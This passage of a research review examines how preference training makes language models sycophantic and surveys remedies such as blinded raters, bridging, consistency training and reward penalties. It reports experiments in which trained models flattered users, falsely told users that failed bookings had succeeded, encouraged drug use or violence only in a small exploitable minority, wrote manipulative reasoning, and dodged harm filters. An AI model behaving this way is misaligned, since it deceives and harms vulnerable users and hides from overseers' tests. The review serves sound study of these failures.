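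The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. After each batch of conversations, they trained it to make replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the rejected ones less likely. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which works with verdicts on single answers and doesn't need pairs. They then collected conversations with the updated model and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the users in most settings, and GPT-4o mini played them in one where Llama was not realistic enough.

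In the political setting, users asked about charged topics in ways that revealed their opinions. The model already tended to agree with them, and training strengthened this tendency until the model agreed with even the most extreme views. The ratings were enough to teach it to infer the opinion from the question and match it.

In a setting where users wanted to book a trip, none of them could see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. This trick doesn't depend on who the user is, so it would work just as well on annotators the model knows nothing about.

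In the therapy setting, where users talked about temptations such as drug use, violence or theft, the model had to distinguish more carefully between users. In the most relevant version, 98% of users rewarded sound advice and 2% would reward encouragement to give in. Background descriptions portrayed the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as people who made their own decisions. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the model seems to need only some cue that correlates with the ratings.

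The other 98% of users could not offset this small group's ratings, because they weren't rating the replies the group received. Encouraging everybody would have pleased one user in fifty and displeased the rest, but encouraging only users with the right cue pleased everyone. Users differed in how much they wanted to hear agreement. That diversity protects against tailoring as long as the model can't tell people apart, but here it could. As a result, a pool in which almost everyone valued honest advice still trained a model to withhold it from the few who didn't.

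Standard tests missed the change. Scores on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues often barely moved, even when every simulated user was exploitable. When 2% of users were exploitable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Misbehaviour towards one user in fifty can raise an average over all users by at most two percentage points, and a test whose prompts lack the cue won't trigger it.

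Williams and colleagues also trained a model with 10% exploitable users, then had it write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often planned to manipulate the user for that supposed benefit. They had not trained the model on written reasoning, so the change in its advice had spread to its explanations. The stated concern for the user could reassure someone who read those explanations, although the manipulative passages would be a warning.

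### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

The experiment shows how training responds to exploitable ratings, but not how many real people would give them. The simulated users approved of encouragement to take drugs, whereas the participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues only rated agreeing answers 9% higher in quality. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting and argue only that it is plausible for small minorities. The 2% result makes that argument much stronger because it means exploitable users needn't be common.

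A real minority might be harder to spot, though. The background descriptions gave the model a reliable cue from the first message, but people who want reassurance may write much like people who want advice. Real ratings are also sparser and noisier. A few thousand consistent ratings from simulated users could be easier to learn from than a larger number of real ones, so how quickly the model learned is weak evidence about deployed systems.

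Harmful behaviour also increased when Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, received the same training. Williams and colleagues also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues with human evaluators, in which RLHF led models to mislead people into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. Because those evaluators were outside annotators, the experiments support the claim that training can lead models to exploit human weaknesses, but not that it leads them to single out individuals. A full replication would require releasing a model repeatedly and training it on real users' ratings, which Williams and colleagues considered too costly, and ethically doubtful in settings such as therapy.

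### One conflict from both sides

Researchers can also look for tailoring in released models. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models may be sycophantic, or they may apply more lenient moral standards than those people. Describing the same conflict to a model from each side helps to distinguish these explanations, because a model with a consistent view of who was wrong can't side with both.

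Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 1,591 such pairs for *ELEPHANT*. Each pair began with a Reddit post whose writer the forum had judged to be in the right. GPT-4o then retold the story from the point of view of the person in the wrong. The researchers gave each version to a model separately and allowed it only two verdicts, "at fault" or "not at fault". They measured the share of pairs in which the model found neither writer at fault.

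The average across 11 models was 48%. Some later tests used the same pairs or a sample of them.

| Model | Both sides cleared | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | Cheng and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | Cheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 22% | Cheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 25% | Naveed and Fain |
| GPT-4o | 40% | Cheng and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | Cheng and colleagues |
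| Llama-3-8B | 68% | Cheng and colleagues |

When the models could answer freely, they emotionally validated both writers in 60% of pairs and accepted both writers' framing of the situation in 76%. A model can give consistent verdicts and still accept each writer's version of events. Claude and Gemini rarely cleared both writers outright, but they accepted both framings in 59% and 46% of pairs, respectively.

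A model that tossed a coin for each verdict would clear both sides 25% of the time, so a low rate of clearing both isn't proof of good judgement. The forced choice also leaves out a verdict the forum allows, that nobody was at fault, so a model with lenient but consistent standards would have to clear both writers. In one version of a pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a bar without making dinner. In the other, a parent asks about going out for a "much-needed night" with co-workers. A reasonable person might excuse both. Each narrator also stresses different facts, which changes what the model knows, so some of the difference between verdicts may be a fair response to a different story.

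Still, the forum found one side at fault in every pair, and a rate of 65% or more is hard to explain by difficult cases alone.

The newest comparison shows that the same model can behave quite differently depending on how people access it. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four recent models on 1,000 of the pairs, through both consumer websites and developer interfaces. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides 24.2 percentage points more often on the website, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both in only 43.0% of pairs on the website, compared with 82.3% through the developer interface. The website verdicts were far from random, as 91.4% of pairs got the same result in all three runs.

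The websites add instructions and other features that outsiders can't fully see, and Klem and Peters couldn't tell which of these caused the differences. But instructions alone can have a large effect. Naveed and Fain ran the test on the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini from their study of political discussions. The objective version cleared both sides in 19% of pairs, the ordinary one in 25%, the mildly sycophantic one in 41% and the strongly sycophantic one in 63%.

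Participants rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and the other three about the same. Training on such ratings would therefore push a model away from the most consistent version, but would do little to make it more sycophantic than it already was. Reasoning before answering may help with consistency. Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less of this two-sided approval in DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it replies.

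### How much of this comes from preference training?

A finished model has been through several kinds of training, and we can't tell from the flipped pairs which kind made it side with the writer. Cheng and colleagues looked for a source in preference data, using pairs of answers to requests for advice. Of the preferred answers, 38% validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the others. Preferred answers were also more often indirect, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing, which was the models' strongest tendency. If preference data fully explained the models' behavior, we would expect raters to favor answers that accept the user's framing too.

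*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach, testing three small open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In one test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model which of two positions it supports. A model that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half the time.

| Model | After pre-training | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
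|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three models matched the user's opinion more than 70% of the time before any assistant training. A model at this stage continues text, and the most likely continuation after a description of someone's beliefs is an answer that fits them, so the match needn't be flattery. The figure had risen for all three by the end of instruction tuning, although most of SmolLM3's rise came in an extra stage between pre-training and instruction tuning. Preference training raised it noticeably only for Tülu 3. The biggest late increase came in OLMo 3's final stage, which used reinforcement learning with checkable answers and no human preferences.

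Across this test and two others, one of them based on ELEPHANT, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. They also note that the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in instruction tuning as in preference training.

This is a serious objection to any account that blames raters alone, but it is weaker than it first appears. The averages combine large changes in opposite directions. When users had behaved badly, preference training made OLMo 3 validate them more often (88%, up from 74%) but accept their framing less often (70%, down from 88%). Many of the example conversations for instruction tuning also came from more advanced models that had already gone through preference training, so instruction tuning may have passed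 on some of the raters' influence. And in all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity.

The results also fit the theorems of Shapira and colleagues better than the paper's title suggests. In those theorems, training amplifies tendencies the model already has. A model that already matches the user 92% of the time has little room to match more often. Yang and colleagues also did not isolate the case in which people rate answers to their own prompts, where the incentive to tailor should be strongest.

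If a model already tends to agree with users before preference training, however, a diverse pool of raters would leave that tendency unchanged even if their biases cancelled out perfectly. To remove it, raters would have to mark down answers that agree with them, which they have little reason to do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback contributing to sycophancy in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The company began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained about extravagant praise. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the new version had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

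OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour more agreeable answers. Memory had made the effects worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

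OpenAI's checks before release would not have stopped a model that people liked. Offline evaluations looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to prefer it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide the launch specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

The account is good evidence that user ratings can push a widely used model in the direction the theory predicts. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users rate replies to their own messages, and the problem occurred even though this pool was about as large and varied as any developer could assemble.

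OpenAI's GPT-4o update is much weaker evidence about tailoring. A model can follow a single policy of praising everyone's ideas without knowing what anyone believes, and OpenAI didn't report whether the updated model took opposite sides with users who held opposite views. It also didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings. GPT-4o was already siding with both parties to a conflict before the update. The November 2024 version cleared both sides in 40% of the ELEPHANT pairs.

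## Changes to rating that remove the advantage of tailoring

A model gains from tailoring its answers when it can tell what a rater believes, when only people who share that belief judge the answer, and when the reward model learns to score tailored answers highly. Developers can try to remove any of these conditions, or use something other than a human rater to judge answers. Most of these remedies have worked at least partly in experiments, but they tend to fail when indirect clues reveal the rater's view or when nobody can say in advance which answer is right.

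### Hiding the rater's view

The simplest change is to have people rate answers to prompts that somebody else wrote. If the pool is evenly split, siding with the prompt's author then doesn't raise a model's average rating. But the developer loses some information, because a stranger can't tell whether an explanation of batteries suited the beginner who asked for it. One compromise is to let authors rate clarity and usefulness while strangers judge the substance. The strangers should give their own opinion, since raters who imagine themselves as the author may take the author's side.

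Developers can also withhold stored profiles from the model. Because profiles that fit the user increased inappropriate agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that memory systems may need to withhold them, or summarize them differently, when a question calls for factual correction. The model would still see any opinion in the message itself unless someone edited it out.

Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this kind of editing in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash up, with a statement from each party. They included both statements in full in every prompt and swapped only the labels "my side" and "their side", so the model had the same facts whichever party was the user, unlike with the retold Reddit stories in ELEPHANT. The labels still shifted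 GPT-4.1's verdict towards the user by an average of 9.34 in log-odds, enough to take a model from about 1% to about 99% in favour of one party. The shift for Qwen2.5-7B was 16.10.

Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. Both models still favoured the user when Christian and Mazor told them to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if they did not have that information. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 favoured the other party instead.

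Using a blinded copy of the model worked much better. Christian and Mazor replaced the labels with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", asked a fresh copy of the model the question, and showed the copy's verdict to the original model. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 79% of the time, and more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Some bias therefore remained, although far less than before. A developer could avoid the remaining bias by giving the user the copy's answer directly, but the copy would also lack any relevant personal details.

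Removing the details that a model could tailor its answer to is hard to automate. In these disputes, the models rarely consulted a blinded copy unprompted, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. In a related experiment on race and gender, where the models had to write the edited question themselves, GPT-4.1 left in a gendered pronoun 18% or 33% of the time, depending on the instruction, and Qwen did so 65% or 78% of the time. Political opinions are probably harder to remove than pronouns, because they affect which facts people mention and which words they choose.

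The editing doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the earlier example, tailoring beat a balanced answer only if the model guessed the rater's view correctly more than 75% of the time. Editing that reduced its accuracy from 90% to 70% would remove the advantage, even if many clues remained. But when raters can't see what is wrong with an answer that agrees with them, tailoring has the advantage whenever the model guesses better than chance, so the editing would have to reduce its accuracy to chance.

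Blinding also applies only during training. Raters would no longer reward tailored answers, but users of the finished model would still write messages full of opinions. Yang and colleagues found that models already tend to match users' opinions before any assistant training. Training only on edited questions would not specifically discourage this.

### Showing one answer to both camps

A developer can make the rater's view useless to the model, instead of hiding it, by showing every answer to people on both sides. An answer written to please a supporter of a higher minimum wage then also goes to an opponent. The strictest version gives each answer the lower of the two sides' scores. The table applies this version to the earlier example, in which agreement adds 0.2 to a rater's score and disagreement subtracts 0.2. It also includes a true answer that opponents don't want to hear.

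| Answer | Quality | Supporters | Opponents | Average of the two camps | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced but vague | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| One-sided, for a higher minimum wage | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| True, but unwelcome to opponents | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Tailored answers scored 0.8 when each rater saw only the version meant for them. Here each version scores like the one-sided answer, so tailored answers score lower than the balanced one whether the developer uses the average or the lower score.

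A diverse pool helps here because opponents' low scores count against the one-sided answer. The lower-score rule works even when the camps are unequal in size. In a pool with 80% supporters, the one-sided answer narrowly beats the balanced one on a plain average, with 0.72, but its score from the less favourable camp is still 0.4.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, works on a similar principle. Users write short notes on misleading posts, other users rate them, and X publishes a note only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. Researchers call this bridging. Meta uses a bridging algorithm too, according to *Community Notes* (2025). The formula behind X's version, as *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets it out, predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

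$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, and $i_u$ is how generous the rater tends to be. The terms $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness apart from viewpoint. To be published, a note needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 and an $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet other conditions, such as a minimum balance of helpful votes (*Needs More Ratings*, 2026).

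To apply the formula to the table, we can place supporters at +1 on the scale and opponents at −1, and ignore $\mu$ and $i_u$. The one-sided answer's scores of 0.8 and 0.4 then fit exactly with $i_n = 0.6$ and $f_n = 0.2$, while the balanced answer has $i_n = 0.7$ and $f_n = 0$. In this simple case, $i_n$ is the average an answer would get if the two camps were the same size, whatever their actual sizes. The real system is somewhat stricter with divisive notes, because it penalizes large values of $i_n$ five times as heavily as large values of $f_n$ when fitting the formula. Where either term could explain the votes, it therefore tends to attribute them to viewpoint.

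X doesn't have to ask raters about their politics, because its algorithm learns their viewpoints from votes alone, by finding what best explains why people vote differently (*Rescuing Counterspeech*, 2024). But this works only if many people rate overlapping sets of notes, and *Needs More Ratings* puts the full table at about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. Few preference datasets have that kind of overlap, so a developer who wanted to use bridging would have to pay for more judgements of the same answers or ask raters for their views beforehand.

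The scale also has only one dimension, which X justifies in its documentation as a way to avoid overfitting, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). People who disagree about fasting or parenting may not differ on that dimension, so each of those subjects would need raters who disagree about it.

### What approval from both sides costs

The last row of the table shows the main drawback of the lower-score rule. Opponents give the true answer 0.6, so it loses to a vague answer that offends nobody. An unwelcome true answer wins only if it is better than the vague one by more than the agreement bonus. A model trained under this rule would learn to be evasive on the questions where one camp is badly mistaken.

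The plain average of the two camps' scores doesn't have this problem, since the true answer gets 0.8 and wins. If each camp counts equally, the average removes the reward for tailoring and still lets a good answer win even if one camp disapproves of it. However, raters would have to score the answers, because the two can tie if raters only pick a winner.

Community Notes gives some idea of how hard it is to win approval from both camps. *Community Notes* cites research that only about 10% of notes are published, and other research that the notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least in some domains. The threshold screens out notes that too few people rated as well as notes that divided raters. In one group of 152,749 notes that *Needs More Ratings* followed, 68.8% received no further ratings from established raters after the first three days. Paying raters would fix the shortage of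 ratings, but it wouldn't make the two camps agree.

Rewarding raters for agreeing with the final verdict would give them a reason to guess that verdict, much as Prendergast's worker guesses what the boss thinks. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) notes that users who marked a note as helpful may get negative feedback if the system later classes it as unhelpful. If raters guessed to avoid such feedback, their ratings would be less independent, and a large pool would give the developer less information.

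Neither scoring rule can catch a misconception that both camps share, and people who disagree about the minimum wage may well believe the same myth about the brain.

### Asking the same question under opposed views

Developers can also compare a model's answers when users with different opinions ask the same question, and penalize differences in substance. This method needs no raters. It also trains the model on messages that contain opinions, which blinding does not.

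Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They had a model answer a multiple-choice question, then added a line in which the user said they liked one of the wrong answers, and trained the model to give its original response anyway. A second method trained the model's internal activity to stay close to what it had been without the added line. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally well across several Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first method did not lower the model's accuracy on ordinary questions.

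One of their preliminary tests suggests how much of the problem comes from processing the user's opinion. When they copied the internal activity from the neutral question into Gemma 2 2B as it processed the version with the user's opinion, the model avoided agreeing with the user's mistake 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they instead trained the model to produce similar activity by itself, the rate was 64%.

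The method assumes that the model answers well when no opinion is present. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) show what can happen when it doesn't. They deliberately made models sycophantic, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used. Matching internal activity raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points, and matching words raised it by 10.0, though the second result varied considerably between runs. These models often gave sycophantic responses even to the neutral prompts, so making their responses more consistent spread the sycophancy.

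Africa and Mani explain that the two sets of results are compatible because Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models that usually gave sound answers to neutral questions. In Africa and Mani's tests on Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in models without prior assistant training and had almost no net effect on the instruction-tuned versions. They advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means first.

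They made the models sycophantic by training them on examples in which every user had correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed the answer. The models went on to confirm wrong answers as well. This supports Bhattacharjee and colleagues' worry about preference data in which most users are right, since the models learned to agree from examples in which agreeing was always correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing and reweighting the data so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correction. Adding more mistaken users to the prompts would be an easy first step for a developer.

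A penalty for changing answers could also make a model ignore new evidence from the user. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) handles this by splitting the reward into parts. One part rewards answers close to the answer the model gives for the same evidence without social pressure. When the researchers reverse the evidence, another part rewards an answer only if it adopts the position that the new evidence supports.

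Evasion is the other easy way to be consistent. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to treat matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, the same way. They found that rewarding balance alone pushes a model towards hedging, refusals and "both sides" answers, while rewarding helpfulness alone pushes it to adopt whatever slant the prompt invites. On prompts about balance, they therefore multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, so that an empty answer received no reward even if it was balanced. They mixed in other prompts on which they rewarded helpfulness directly. The share of matched subjects that the model treated evenly, by their measure, rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3%.

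Phan and colleagues varied the subject but not the user's stated opinion, so their results are only indirect evidence about tailoring. Their balance score is also highest for answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer. That is a sensible target when values conflict, but on a factual question the evidence may strongly favor one side.

### Correcting the reward

A developer who already has biased ratings can try to remove the bias from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. When a prompt conveys a false view, it subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses the view:

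$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights that training gives to agreeing and correcting answers, and $\beta$ is the pressure to score well. If agreeing answers already carry less weight than correcting ones, the penalty is zero. Training with this penalty produces the model closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all models that agree with false views no more often than the starting model.

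In the earlier example where every agreeing answer led by one point, the penalty is one point at any pressure, and agreement stays at 20%. In the example with a few unusually charming answers, the penalty depends on the pressure. No penalty is needed at $\beta = 0.1$, because agreement falls anyway, but at $\beta = 1$ the penalty has to be about 1.76. Agreement then returns to 20%, but the charming answers make up about 94% of the agreeing answers, up from 10%. The correction controls how often the model agrees with a mistake, but training can still make that agreement more persuasive.

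Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts that convey false views. Both versions require the developer to know which views are false, because a penalty applied to every prompt would also punish a model for agreeing with users who are right. The penalty also doesn't address contested questions of value, where tailoring can do harm without endorsing anything false.

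The correction also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that people often convey a view through framing, and that a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. Training would tend to reinforce whatever agreement the detector misses. The selective answers about intermittent fasting would be hard to detect because every sentence in them was accurate. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in training.

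The closest experiment is an earlier one, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates how sycophantic an answer is from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted a multiple of its score from the reward. To test this, they had a language model comment on 300 poems, with the user saying in one version that they liked the poem and in another that they disliked it. They generated up to 32 comments at a time and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more comments made the model's opinion of the poem depend more on the user's under the original reward, but less under the corrected one.

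This test doesn't require a correct opinion of each poem, because a model that praises a poem to its admirers and criticizes it to its detractors is tailoring its answers. But the probe did require labelled examples of sycophancy, and Papadatos and Freedman note that probes can be brittle. They also tested the probe only for selecting among finished answers. A model trained against it for thousands of steps would have far more opportunity to learn forms of sycophancy that the probe misses.

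Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) made the reward easier to inspect in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. AI judges score an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. For the sycophancy criterion, the judge compares the answer with newly generated answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, so the score reflects how much the opinion changed the substance.

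The researchers set the initial weights by having each model rank answers, guided by the constitution. Gemma 3 12B's rankings produced a positive weight for sycophancy, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers could correct the sign of Gemma's weight by changing a single number, whereas in an ordinary reward model the preference would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

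A stronger penalty made the trained models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether users said they liked or disliked it. The improvement carried over from poems and mathematical solutions to arguments, which the researchers had left out of training. Users' opinions still had some influence, partly because the judges sometimes underestimated how sycophantic an answer was.

Gaebler and colleagues also tried a more general safeguard that prevents any undesirable criterion from receiving a positive weight, or any desirable one a negative weight. The rankings can then affect how much each criterion matters, but they can't make sycophancy itself count in an answer's favour. The results were similar. The safeguard wouldn't stop a model from earning the same reward indirectly, for instance if the judges gave agreeing answers high marks for warmth. It also doesn't cover behaviour missing from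 the rubric. The experiments selected the best answers from fixed sets, so they don't show how well the rubric would work if the model could keep adapting to it.

Diverse raters could still be useful with this kind of reward. Once the rubric gives no credit for agreeing with the rater, their ratings can help set the weights on accuracy, clarity and other qualities that people on both sides value.

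### Replacing or checking the rater

An AI judge can see the user's opinion in the prompt and may reward answers that support it, even if the judge has no political opinions of its own for a model to exploit. The model then gains by agreeing with every user, as it does when people rate answers to their own prompts and favour those that agree with them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how easily a developer could cause this by accident. For the experiment on AI judges described earlier, they asked Claude Opus to write the grading rubrics and did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validated users' views and marked down answers that challenged them. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

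The 2.95-point gap reported earlier is between these rubrics and their opposites. These rubrics raised inappropriate agreement by about two points compared with a judge that had no particular value to promote. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap was 0.34 points after ten steps and was still growing at the end, so longer training might have widened it. A developer should therefore check any rubric for instructions to agree. Using different AI judges would offer little protection if they all followed the same rubric, since they would share its bias.

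Developers can instead keep human ratings and use an outside judge as a filter. Williams and colleagues had another model examine conversations that simulated users had rated and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a more detailed set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions was clearly best.

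In the travel-booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. In other settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. Users' ratings still rewarded the same result, so the model learned to get it in ways the filter allowed.

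Williams and colleagues also tried mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training examples. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

A rating scheme can also do without an outside judge. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that economists designed for surveys where nobody can check the answers. Respondents give an answer and predict what others will say, and an answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. Here, one model answered each question 64 times, and each response counted as a separate respondent. Training on these scores reduced sycophancy about as well as two methods that use the correct answers, and better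 than a third. The researchers can't yet fully explain why, because rewarding the predictions alone worked nearly as well. They also used only one dataset.

The method would also preserve any mistake the model had already learned. Sixty-four responses from one model mostly repeat the same claims, so they can't correct one another the way people with different sources of information sometimes can.
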